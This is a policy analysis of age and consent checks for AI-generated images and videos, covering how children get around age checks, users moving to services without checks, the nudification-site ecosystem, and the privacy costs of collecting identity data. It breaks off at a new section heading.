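Some social media services infer most users' ages from their behaviour instead of asking for proof. Ofcom found that these services often identified fewer children than it estimated were using them, and some did so consistently. Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in, which may explain part of the gap, but it concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. Inferring consent from a prompt is likely to be harder still, because months of behaviour reveal more about a user's age than one request reveals about a colleague's wishes.

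### What children say they have done

The UK government commissioned a detailed survey of how children get past age checks, BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026). In May 2026, BMG questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,029 children aged 11 to 17, plus 270 others in that age group who had recently used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a device appear to be in another country. BMG weighted the results so that the extra VPN users did not distort them.

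The survey relied on children's own accounts. Most of the children took it after a parent had answered some questions and handed over the device, so some may have hidden what they had done. Others may have exaggerated. But many admitted things their parents didn't know about. BMG compared the two sets of answers and found that 14% of parents were unaware that their child had got past a check.

Of the children, 39% said they had got past at least one age check, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. So about three-quarters of those who had tried had succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt could be much lower, since a child who failed ten times before succeeding would be among the 39%.

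The 39% covers all types of check, and BMG concluded that most of the reported circumvention involved self-declaration. Among all children, 57% had encountered a tick box and 56% a request for their date of birth. Fewer had encountered facial age estimation (26%), a request for government ID (17%), a payment card check (17%) or a third-party app (14%).

About 24% of all children had got past a check by posing as someone else. Multiplying that figure by the share who named each method gives a rough estimate for all children:

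| Method | Share of those who posed as someone else | Estimated share of all children |
|---|---:|---:|
| False date of birth | 45% | 10.8% |
| Parent's or relative's ID | 11% | 2.6% |
| Altered image or disguise | 6% | 1.4% |
| Another person's ID | 5% | 1.2% |

The details seem to come from an optional question that many children skipped. The last column is based on the assumption that the children who skipped it behaved like those who answered.

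Calculating a failure rate for document checks would require the number of underage children who attempted one, which BMG did not measure. The 2.6% can't be used as that rate because most children have never faced a document check and so had no reason to borrow a relative's ID. Dividing 2.6% by the 17% who had been asked for ID gives about 15%, which isn't a failure rate either because some of the 17% were probably old enough for the service and passed with their own ID, and others may have given up. Some may also have used a relative's details in another kind of check.

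The same division for false birth dates gives about 19%, not much higher than the figure for a relative's ID. The survey therefore can't show how much stronger document checks are than declarations. The children, however, saw a large difference. Of those who had been asked for government ID, 86% thought it effective at keeping out people their age, whereas 54% of those who had encountered a tick box thought it ineffective.

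Ofcom has some direct evidence that strong checks keep children out. It tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 in two phases, before and after pornography sites introduced checks. Five children visited pornography sites in both phases. Their visits to Pornhub, which began checking ages in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8. This suggests that the check deterred these children from using Pornhub, but five children are too few for a reliable estimate, and some children in the study went to sites without checks instead.

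In an Ofcom survey, 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got around a highly effective age check in the previous 12 months, although 16% said they knew how. The 5% is much lower than BMG's 39%, but the two results are compatible because Ofcom's question covered a single year and left out checks that only ask users to tick a box or give a birth date. Ofcom's figure is more relevant to a provider considering a strong check. But it is a share of all the teenagers surveyed, including those who never tried to get around a check, and Ofcom warns that some may have been reluctant to admit it.

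BMG asked the children who had got past a check what might make them less likely to do so again. The most common answers were harder or more accurate checks (44%), the risk of a permanent account ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%). An account ban would deter few of the users in the earlier example of false consent declarations, but a teenager may have more to lose, with years of friends and posts tied to one account.

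### VPN use since July 2025

A child can use a VPN to appear to be in a country where the service doesn't check ages. In BMG's survey, 10% of all children said they had got past a check by using settings or tools that changed their apparent location. The question did not mention VPNs, because BMG didn't want to teach children the method.

VPN use in the UK rose sharply when the July 2025 rules took effect. Ofcom initially reported that the number of people using VPN apps each day had doubled to about 1.5 million and then fallen to 900,000 by November. The Independent (2025) puts the earlier number at about 650,000, so use in November was still almost 40% higher than before the rules.

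Ofcom has since switched its data supplier from the analytics company Apptopia to Similarweb, according to its *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. Similarweb's figures show a more lasting increase, from 1.2 million daily VPN users before the rules to 2.2 million afterwards. Both companies' figures are estimates. In ISPreview's *Ofcom monitoring UK VPN use due to circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025), Ofcom said its supplier at the time used models to estimate usage and provided only totals for each app, with no information about individual users.

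The app figures therefore can't show how many of the new users were children, or why people used a VPN. An adult, for example, may have wanted to avoid showing a passport to a pornography site. Surveys suggest that children account for some of the increase, but don't establish how much. In October 2025, 4% of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months. In BMG's survey, 22% of children who had used a VPN said they wanted to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games, and 30% said they wanted to keep their activity private.

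A VPN gets a user past a check only if the service applies different rules in different countries. X's block on some newly generated Grok images had this weakness because it applied only in certain places. An AI provider could avoid it by requiring proof of consent worldwide.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms can face penalties, but children and parents can't. The UK government plans a similar restriction for spring 2027.

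Under Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to the country's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026). Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that they had blocked more than 300,000 more accounts by March 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its own total for the first year at 1.5 million teenagers' accounts, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

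However, one child can have several accounts and can open a new one after losing another. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better measure by following the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, from just before the rule to about three months after it. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Of the children who had an account before the rule, about seven in ten still had one and about a quarter had none. Use fell even less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch some platforms without logging in or use a relative's account.

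The 357 children who still had accounts could give more than one reason why. The most common, given by 50.2%, was that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age. Another reason, given by 37.1%, was that their account listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% said a check had misjudged their age. A parent had helped 10.9%, 7.4% had used a VPN, and 12% had got around the restriction some other way, such as with a disguise or someone else's ID.

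Some platforms also made their checks easier to pass. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, found that in some cases children could repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a 15-year-old would have a 37% chance of passing a face estimate with a cut-off at 16. The chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be 75% if the results were independent, so a limit on attempts would help. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* adds that platforms invited children to take an age check even after they had declared an age under 16. Some platforms also did too little to stop children from opening new accounts.

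eSafety is evaluating a rule that it also enforces, so it could have an interest in showing that the rule works or that platforms are to blame when it doesn't. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report, which is some protection against bias. Outside critics have used eSafety's data too. Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, described the progress as "remarkably modest" after an earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents.

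Compliance may have improved since the children's survey in March and April. Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, said tougher penalties had forced platforms to lock out more teenagers. If so, the first results partly reflected how little the platforms had tried, and may understate how well age checks can work.

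### Borrowed identities and consent

The Australian results suggest that an AI provider should focus on requests that never reach its consent check before making small improvements in the check's accuracy. If a check covers a share *c* of forbidden requests and wrongly accepts a share *f* of those it examines, it stops *c*(1 − *f*) of them. With *c* at 50% and *f* at 5%, it stops 47.5%. Reducing *f* to 1% raises that to only 49.5%, but raising *c* to 90% with *f* still at 5% raises it to 85.5%.

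A strong consent check should stop more people than a tick box does, because a convincing imitation takes more effort than a false statement. But the provider has to establish whose identity it has received. In December 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of 18 adult sites £1 million for inadequate age checks. Children could pass one of the checks by uploading a picture of an adult, according to Tom's Guide's *Adult site provider fined £1 million for failing to comply* (2025). That check could establish at most that the picture showed an adult, not that the adult was the user. A consent check has the same flaw if it never compares the speaker with the person depicted.

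A single successful check can also cover later uses by someone else. Ofcom notes that a child may share an account with an adult who has completed the age check. Similarly, if the colleague completed ByteDance's check for one video, the reusable identifier would not show whether she had agreed to the next. Ofcom suggests that services consider repeating age checks after events such as a new login or suspicious behaviour. For consent, it would be more useful to repeat the check when the kind of video changes.

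Borrowing an identity is harder when the provider compares the person giving consent with the person depicted. A child can use almost any adult's ID, and 4% of the children in BMG's survey said a parent had actively helped them get around a check. A man who wants a video of his colleague needs her identity in particular, and she is unlikely to lend it for a video she doesn't want. However, he already has her photograph, so the provider would still depend on its liveness check, which is usually weaker than its face matching.

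## What happens when users can go to another service?

Even a perfect liveness check cannot stop a man from making the video of his colleague on another service. The best measurements of this displacement come from the United States, where 25 states have passed laws since 2023 that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded by blocking visitors from nearly all of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

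### Where the hours went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) followed about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. The owners belonged to a research panel and had installed software that recorded which sites they visited and for how long. The panel's records also show where each owner lives, so a visit through a VPN still counts towards the right state.

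The three economists compared devices in 15 states that had introduced a law with devices in states where Pornhub was still available. In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was 54% lower than the comparison implied it would have been without one. But time on XVideos was about a third higher and time on XNXX about a fifth higher, and total time on adult sites fell by only 8%. Looking only at Pornhub's traffic would therefore greatly overestimate what the laws achieved.

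Brown and colleagues worked out what happened to each part of the time people had spent on the 25 leading sites before the laws.

| What happened to the time | Of every 100 hours on the 25 leading sites | Share of the time on complying sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stayed on sites that never complied | about 50 | not applicable |
| Continued on complying sites, mainly through VPNs | about 30 | 59% |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | about 10 | 21% |
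| Stopped | about 10 | 21% |

On the earlier measures, the restrictions stopped about 41% of the use of complying sites (*s*), and about half of that moved elsewhere (*d*), so only about a fifth of the original use ended. The panel included only adults, whom the laws did not aim to keep out, so *s* here is the share of use that a restriction removes.

Nearly all the time that users moved elsewhere went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues detected no shift to the more than 200,000 smaller adult sites in their data, so displacement seems to have depended on two well-known alternatives.

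### A block is not an age check

The panel has no data on minors, and the indirect evidence about them conflicts. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers might do the same. But the fall was larger on family computers in homes with children than on computers in homes without them.

The software also missed private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although people mostly watch pornography on phones. Brown and colleagues also had to infer VPN use from the time that people in blocked states still spent on complying sites. People may have spent some of that time reading Pornhub's notice about the block, and a few may have lawfully proved their age on another site. Brown and colleagues think these cases are rare, partly because the remaining time on Pornhub did not shrink as people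 got used to the block.

A bigger problem for comparisons with consent checks is that Pornhub blocked whole states, so the study measures the effects of blocking more than those of age checks. A check might drive away fewer people than a block, because an adult can pass it and carry on, but Pornhub's own figures suggest that few bother. Law professor Goldman reports in *How Often Do Consumers Balk at Doing Online Age Authentication?* that, according to Pornhub, its traffic fell by 80% in Louisiana, where it does check ages. Elsewhere, Pornhub has said that more than 99% of users who had to verify their age didn't do so. Pornhub's parent company campaigns for phones and computers to check ages instead of websites, so it has an interest in showing that website checks fail. The Louisiana figure may also miss residents who used a VPN.

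If consent checks put people off to anything like this extent, many of the lost users would have had consent. A colleague might be happy to appear in a birthday video but not want to spend a minute on camera to prove she had agreed. The person making the video could then use a service without the check.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found a similar pattern in Google searches. They compared each state with a law to a weighted mix of states without one. Three months after the laws passed, searches were down 51% for the main complying site, up 48.1% for its main non-complying rival and up 23.6% for VPNs. These percentages can't be added or subtracted, because each has a different starting point and Google publishes only relative search volumes. Searches through a VPN can also appear to come from another state. Agarwal and colleagues (2026),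 as summarised by Brown and colleagues, studied visits to 24 adult sites in five states with laws and ten without. They also found that visits fell overall and shifted towards non-complying sites. All three studies found changes in the same direction, but only the panel data show how much use went where.

Pornhub took a step closer to a consent rule when, after a newspaper article about child sexual abuse on the site, it removed every video it classed as unverified. Madio and colleagues, also cited by Brown and colleagues, found that visitors moved to competing sites. Pornhub acted alone, as an AI provider would if it adopted a strict consent check while its competitors kept their tick boxes.

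British data suggest that fewer users switch to a site's main rivals when those rivals check ages too. After UK checks began in July 2025, visits to both Pornhub and XVideos fell by 47%, and visits to a third site, xHamster, fell by 39%, according to the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks. XVideos had gained users in the American states, but in Britain it lost as large a share as Pornhub. The figures cover only the first nine days of August, and the association's visit totals for Pornhub imply a smaller fall of about 38%. The association estimates that minors make up only about 7% of users, so most of the missing visits must have been by adults. The data don't show how many of those adults used a VPN, went to an obscure site or gave up.

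### Choosing a service without a check

In the British survey by BMG Research, 53% of children said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, more than the 39% who said they had got past one directly. Of all the children surveyed, 37% had chosen a service because it had no check and 34% because its check looked easy to get around, so about 18% had done both.

The survey question covers a child's whole life online, so choosing a harmless game once counts as much as visiting a pornography site every week. The answers can't give a value for *d*. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) calls the evidence that age checks drive users to less safe services "mixed", which seems fair, since a service without an age check is not always more dangerous.

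People who want to avoid an age check have many sites to choose from. In August 2025, Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* tested a million leading websites from Texas and Georgia, which require age checks, and from New York, which does not, looking for software from 30 age-check suppliers. It found the software on only 14.8% of self-labelled adult sites when visited from Texas and 13.7% from Georgia. The true shares are higher, because a site might check ages only at login, and a site that blocks the whole state may not need the software. These figures also count small and large sites equally. About half of the time people spent on the 25 leading sites was on sites that complied in some way.

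The researchers also found age-check software on more than 500 sites in New York, most of them covered by other states' laws. Some companies evidently find it simpler to apply one rule everywhere, and an AI provider could do the same with a consent check.

### Fines on sites that don't comply

Governments can reduce displacement by making the alternative services comply too, but fines are hard to collect. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the sites are based abroad, and some companies have deliberately set up in places where little information about owners is public.

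However, several companies changed their sites even though fines are hard to collect. Youngtek, which runs four adult sites, broke the rules from 25 July to 22 September 2025 and has since added age checks to all four. Ofcom did not fine it until May 2026, so the investigation may have mattered more than the fine. When Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of Xgroovy £730,000 in September, it reported that the company had added a check and then blocked British visitors altogether. According to Ofcom, the site Fapello also blocked the UK. Ofcom chose to pursue and publicise these cases, so they don't show how a typical site would respond.

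Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Texas's age-check law was in force for months before Pornhub acted on it. The state's attorney general sued Pornhub's parent company on 26 February 2024, and Pornhub blocked Texas on 14 March.

A site that blocks users in a country can easily let them back in. Griffiths explained that Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its British income only while the site is breaking the rules; an unpaid fine is not enough. He suggested that Parliament allow orders against sites that have withdrawn but could return, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site. Without such powers, a regulator may have to start again each time an operator changes its web address.

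### What AI users can switch to

A user who fails a consent check can run an open-weight model on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the two most popular versions of the image model Stable Diffusion together had about 5 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of those downloads presumably had nothing to do with deepfakes.

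The same researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, also found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable add-ons that adapt a general model to reproduce one particular person. Nearly all were on a site called Civitai. People had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 add-ons the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. The descriptions of many add-ons indicated that they were for making sexual images.

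These add-ons depict ordinary people as well as celebrities, including Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone can make one of a colleague from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The total excludes add-ons that people share privately, and it predates any removals since early 2025. Hawkins and colleagues judged the add-ons by their names, tags and descriptions, without generating any images with them. Their figures therefore measure the availability of add-ons rather than the number of forbidden images people have made.

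Nudification websites take even less effort, because the user only has to upload a photograph. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 sites that can produce sexual images of real people. Together they have more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular has 9 million. Most offer some images free and then charge as little as $1 each. The 40 million may count people who visited several sites more than once, and some of the sites are face-swapping or photo-editing tools that people also use for other purposes. But the researchers found the sites through ordinary search engines, so they will have missed others.

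It is unclear how fast the audience is growing. Fortune (2023) cited a count of 24 million visitors to such sites in September 2023. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tracked ten leading sites, which had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. The two counts covered different sets of sites.

Users can also try another mainstream provider. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification threads on the forum 4chan, found links to general services such as Grok and Meta AI alongside specialist sites. If one large provider checks consent and another doesn't, users could switch to the second, as they did to XVideos in the American states.

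These studies show that alternatives exist and attract large audiences. None of them followed individual users from one AI service to another, so they can't show how many people would switch after failing a consent check.

### How much one provider can change

A provider's effect on the total number of forbidden videos depends on its share of them (*m*), the fraction of that share it stops (*s*), and the fraction of the stopped videos that moves to other services (*d*). The total falls by *m* × *s* × (1 − *d*). The American data fit this formula. Complying sites accounted for about 51% of the time spent on the leading sites, the restrictions stopped 41% of that time, and half of what they stopped moved to other sites, so total time fell by about 10%.

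The table below applies the formula to a hypothetical market where people would make 10,000 forbidden videos a month if no provider ran a check. All the percentages are assumptions.

| Who runs the check | *m* | *s* | *d* | Videos stopped | Made elsewhere | Prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One large provider | 30% | 80% | 50% | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The same provider, with more circumvention | 30% | 40% | 50% | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
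| The same provider, with very similar rivals | 30% | 80% | 90% | 2,400 | 2,160 | 240 |
| A small provider | 5% | 80% | 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Two large providers together | 60% | 80% | 30% | 4,800 | 1,440 | 3,360 |

In the first case, the provider could report that it had stopped 80% of forbidden videos, even though the total fell by only 12%. Two large providers acting together prevent 3,360 videos, compared with 2,400 if each prevented 1,200. The difference comes from the lower *d*, because a user whom one provider turns away can no longer go to the other. A provider deciding how strict to be should therefore care a lot about what its largest competitors do.

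A provider may also prevent more videos by reducing displacement than by improving its check. In the first case, raising *s* from 80% to 90% would prevent another 150 videos, but lowering *d* from 50% to 40% would prevent another 240. However, a provider controls its own check and has little influence over *d*.

The formula counts videos, but some videos do more harm than others. If a video that moves elsewhere does *h* times as much harm as the one it replaces, total harm falls by *m* × *s* × (1 − *d* × *h*). If *d* is 50%, the check leaves total harm unchanged when *h* is 2 and increases it when *h* is higher. An *h* of 2 or more seems unlikely for a fake speech, which does much the same damage wherever the user makes it. It is more plausible for a man who asked for a picture of his colleague in a swimsuit and ended up on a site that produces nudes by default. *h* could also be below 1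 if the other service makes less convincing videos.

### Why AI users may behave differently

One free pornography site is a close substitute for another, but image and video generators differ in quality. A cheap website is enough to make a nude still image, while a convincing video of a colleague giving a speech, with her voice and gestures, is harder to make on a home computer. Users who want nude images are therefore probably more likely to switch services than users who want realistic video. Most mainstream providers also ban nude images already, so they may generate only a small share of them, and a consent check could make more difference to fake speeches. The advantage in video may not last, because open-weight models keep improving and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

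People also switch more readily when the alternative is famous and easy to use. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg et al., 2025) mentions that 3 million people temporarily moved to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu within two days when a US law threatened TikTok. Running an open-weight model takes a suitable computer and some patience, but using a nudification website takes neither, so the effort of switching does little to keep people from using one.

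Impulsive users may be easier to stop. Demand for Grok's images surged when Elon Musk posted his bikini picture, although nudification sites had been available for years. Presumably, many of the people requesting images were joining a craze and would not have looked for another site if Grok had blocked their requests.

Grok also offered an audience that a separate website doesn't, because its pictures appeared under the woman's post. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive for making these images. A man who makes the picture elsewhere can still post it under her photograph, but he has to upload it himself, which gives the platform another chance to stop it. Still, the institute counted more than 5.7 million visits to nudification tools from mainstream social media, including 1.3 million from X.

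A man who wants to humiliate a colleague may need only one fake picture, so he has to find a permissive service only once and can then copy the file as often as he likes. By contrast, a viewer who loses access to a pornography site has to get around the restriction every time he returns. A consent check on a mainstream service therefore probably does more to reduce the number of casual fakes than to protect someone from a determined user.

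### Putting pressure on the alternatives

Lawmakers have begun to target the suppliers of nudification tools as well as their users. The EU's ban on these tools took effect in 2026, as Jarovsky reported. The UK government chose to introduce its own ban through the Crime and Policing Act 2026. An offence in a UK Act applies only once it comes into force, so prosecutors may not be able to use the ban yet, even though the Act has passed.

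These bans face two difficulties. First, a ban on tools designed for nudification would miss general open-weight models and tools built for other purposes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found articles and forum posts that recommended ordinary photo editors and face-swapping tools for undressing people. Second, operators often work across borders. In April 2026, 163 of the 181 sites in the study appeared to be accessible from the UK. Ofcom's experience with pornography sites suggests that some operators would block British visitors when a regulator pursued them, and that few would pay a fine.

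Companies that help people find or use these tools are easier to reach than the operators. App stores have already responded. The institute's researchers easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. An earlier investigation by Indicator led Google to remove three apps. However, removing apps does not affect the websites that offer these tools.

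Advertising and search mostly bring in new users. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms during 2025, even though Meta had said it would act against them. Among the ten most visited sites in the institute's study, 52.4% of the traffic came from people who went straight to the site, 25% from search engines, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertisements. Even if search engines and advertising companies cut these sites off, regular users could still type in the address.

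The sites also depend on a small number of technical suppliers. In a sample of 85 nudification sites, Indicator found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62, and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. If Amazon and Cloudflare refused to serve them, most of the sample would have to find new suppliers at once. Moving would take time and money, and some smaller operators might close.

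Payment companies have less control than they might appear to. Many sites display the logos of well-known payment firms to look trustworthy but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some accept Telegram Stars, a virtual currency that customers can buy through Apple's or Google's app store, so those two companies could also restrict this source of income. Cutting off payments would hurt the operators more than a user who wants only one picture, since most sites give away the first few images.

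Model-sharing sites could remove add-ons that reproduce real people without examining any generated images. Hawkins and colleagues found 35,000 of these add-ons, most of them by searching for Civitai's own "Celebrity" tag, and the add-ons usually carried the person's name. The add-ons also broke the hosting sites' terms, so the hosts needed no new rule to take them down. Removal would make add-ons harder to find, but it would not affect copies people had already downloaded or made at home.

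Social media platforms can act on an image wherever it was made. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such measures could catch a nude image of the colleague whether it came from an open-weight model or a mainstream service, but only if the user posts it where the platform can check.

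## What do the checks cost in privacy and access?

To stop fakes of the colleague, a provider has to recognise her, which means handling data about her face. Companies have already collected facial data and identity documents from millions of people for online age checks. Thieves have stolen some of these documents, and some adults have given up lawful services because they couldn't or wouldn't provide documents.

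### Where the data goes

A document check collects the most data, because users hand over their name, date of birth and document number as well as a new picture of their face. Matching software converts this picture and the one on the document into templates, sets of numbers it can compare. Estimating age from a face requires only the new picture. The software can do this without anyone storing the photograph or data derived from it, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's ongoing test of age-estimation software. Face recognition compares two images, so the company running it has to keep an earlier image or ask for one.

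If a site runs the check itself, it can link users' names to what they watch or make there. If an outside firm runs it, the site may receive only a yes or no. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, the main report of an Australian study of age-checking products, found this separation useful because specialist firms more clearly limited their use of data to producing an age result. But such a firm may learn which sites its users visit, and it holds data from many sites in one place.

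The check can also run on the user's phone, which then sends the site only the result. One company in the trial, One Click Group, ties an encrypted proof of age to the device and stores no data on a server. The site then has to trust that the user hasn't tampered with the phone.

Users can rarely tell how long a company keeps their data. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 firms, according to the Australian Government, and found that the firms had generally thought carefully about privacy. However, some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. These firms had no specific guidance and were anticipating what regulators might want. According to the trial, this could lead to "unnecessary and disproportionate" data collection and retention. Firms have an obvious reason to keep such records, which would help them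 show regulators that they had done their job.

### What thieves have taken

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into 5CA, a customer service contractor. Discord estimated in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder may have obtained photographs of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed larger numbers, which Discord told The Record were incorrect and part of an extortion attempt.

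5CA held the documents because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. If a light check makes a mistake and the user appeals, the company may collect much more sensitive data. TikTok users who appeal an age finding, for example, can send a selfie with an ID or a photograph with a parent, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

A much larger breach became public in September 2026 at IDScan, an American company whose customers include entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. Staff scan a visitor's ID at the door, and IDScan stores the scan to compare with later ones. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that the company estimated 13 to 15 million people were affected. The hackers claimed to have more than 150 million licences. Their total may count some people several times, but IDScan did not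 explain how it reached its own figure. The company posted a notice on its website and told search engines not to list the page, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*.

These checks were done in person, but websites ask for the same documents. IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the intruder's access from 4 April to 2 September, or 151 days. A long intrusion limits how much a firm gains by deleting data quickly. If a firm checks 10,000 documents a day and keeps them for three years, an intruder with 151 days of access can copy about 12.5 million. If the firm deletes them after a day, the intruder can still copy about 1.5 million, because new ones keep arriving. Quick deletion would cut the loss by nearly nine-tenths, while a check that never sent the document off the user's phone would leave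 nothing on the server to steal.

### Who gets turned away

Age-estimation software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. NIST compares results by age, sex and region of birth, using region as a rough proxy for ethnicity. It doesn't compare them by skin tone, because Hanaoka and colleagues think skin tone is hard to determine from photographs and is only one of many features that could affect an estimate.

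In NIST's August 2025 results, software set to challenge anyone it estimated to be under 25 sent between 3.6% and 14.4% of adults aged 18 to 71 to a further check, depending on the program. People aged 18 to 24 probably accounted for most of those challenged, although they made up only 13% of the total because NIST gave every year of age equal weight. The program that challenged the fewest adults let through 12.8% of minors, on a weighted average. Another challenged 13.9% of adults and let through only 0.6% of minors.

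A further check doesn't exclude anyone who can pass it, but people usually have to provide more data. Among a million adults spread evenly across those ages, between 36,000 and 144,000 would have to provide further evidence, such as a document. A more cautious face estimate would require more adults to do this, which would increase the number of stored documents a thief might find.

Men may face more of these demands than women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in results from May 2026, Entrust's software wrongly judged 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women to be under the age limit. These rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

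With children, the errors are often in the opposite direction. In the August 2025 results, Yoti's newest software classified 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or over, compared with 1.2% of boys from the same region. Both patterns would arise if the software tended to overestimate young women's ages, because more girls would pass the check and fewer women would have to prove their age.

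Differences by region can be just as large. Lighthouse Reports' *Using a leaked report and NIST data to audit facial age estimation* analysed NIST's data on software that Cognitec, a German company, submitted in April 2026. The software judged more than half of 16-year-old West Africans to be adults, but fewer than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. A West African teenager was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to pass as an adult when the threshold was 18, and more than ten times as likely when it was 24, although the higher threshold reduced errors overall. Cognitec replied that every program in NIST's test shows demographic bias and that its own bias is low compared with software of similar accuracy.

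If the software mistakes a child for an adult, a pornography site lets the child in. Lighthouse Reports was investigating a British plan to use the software on asylum seekers, and there the same error could deny a child the protections that minors receive.

Biometric Update notes that the gaps between demographic groups are narrowing in NIST's newest results. The Australian trial found that performance was broadly consistent across groups and that differences by race were within recognised tolerances, although developers had too little training data on Indigenous people. A system can meet such a tolerance overall and still perform badly for one combination of age, sex and region.

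These error rates matter when a provider applies stricter rules to pictures of children, as OpenAI did with Sora. If a young-looking woman's friend uploaded a photograph of her, the filter might treat her as a child, and she wouldn't be there to show an ID. The rates don't apply to consent checks, which compare faces instead of guessing ages.

Some adults have no ID to show. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement at the University of Maryland estimates that 2.6 million adult US citizens lack any government photo ID. University of Maryland's *New Voter ID Laws May Stop Millions From Participating in 2024 Election* estimates that 20.76 million voting-age Americans have no current driving licence, the most common kind of photo ID, and found that young adults and people of colour were the most likely to lack current photo ID. Some of these people could use a passport or a facial age estimate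 instead, so the number excluded depends on how many methods a service accepts.

Many other adults could pass a check but are unwilling to take one. In Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness*, 69% of Britons supported age checks on platforms that may host harmful content, but only 19% said they would submit proof of age to a dating app and 14% to a pornography site. The poll may overstate how many people would refuse, since British users have completed tens of millions of age checks.

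In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 45% of adults who didn't want to verify their identity for pornography had turned to sites without checks and 29% had used a VPN, according to ISPreview's *Survey Warns a Third of UK Adults Use VPNs* (2026). The foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* reports that 47% of respondents had cut down since the checks began, which the charity welcomes for people worried about their habits. It's harder to see a benefit when a check leads someone to abandon a birthday video that everyone in it would have been happy to make.

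### Why consent takes more data than age

An age check collects data from a user who chose the service and can leave, but a consent check collects data from the person being depicted. Before someone can make even a harmless video of a colleague, the colleague has to give a recording of her face to a company she has no relationship with.

Protecting her from unwanted videos can require even more. If she asks a provider to block every video that shows her, the provider needs a template of her face and has to compare it with every face that users upload, including those of people who never asked for protection. Someone who objects to face recognition would have to submit to it to be protected. The provider could instead ask each user to name the person in the photograph and then contact her. That requires far fewer comparisons, but it gives the provider her contact details and shows that she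 and the user have some connection.

A consent check also creates a record that an age check doesn't need. A firm that has confirmed someone is over 18 can pass on the answer and delete the evidence. A consent record has to show who allowed whom to do what, and when, and the provider has to keep it for as long as someone might dispute the video or withdraw permission. Together, these records would reveal which couples made private pictures together, which employees appeared in their employer's advertisements and which requests people refused. The provider can replace names with random account numbers, but it still needs a way to contact each person.

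If the colleague complains about a video, the same records show who claimed to have her permission. Deleting them early protects her from a breach but makes her complaint harder to pursue.

### The law on scanning faces

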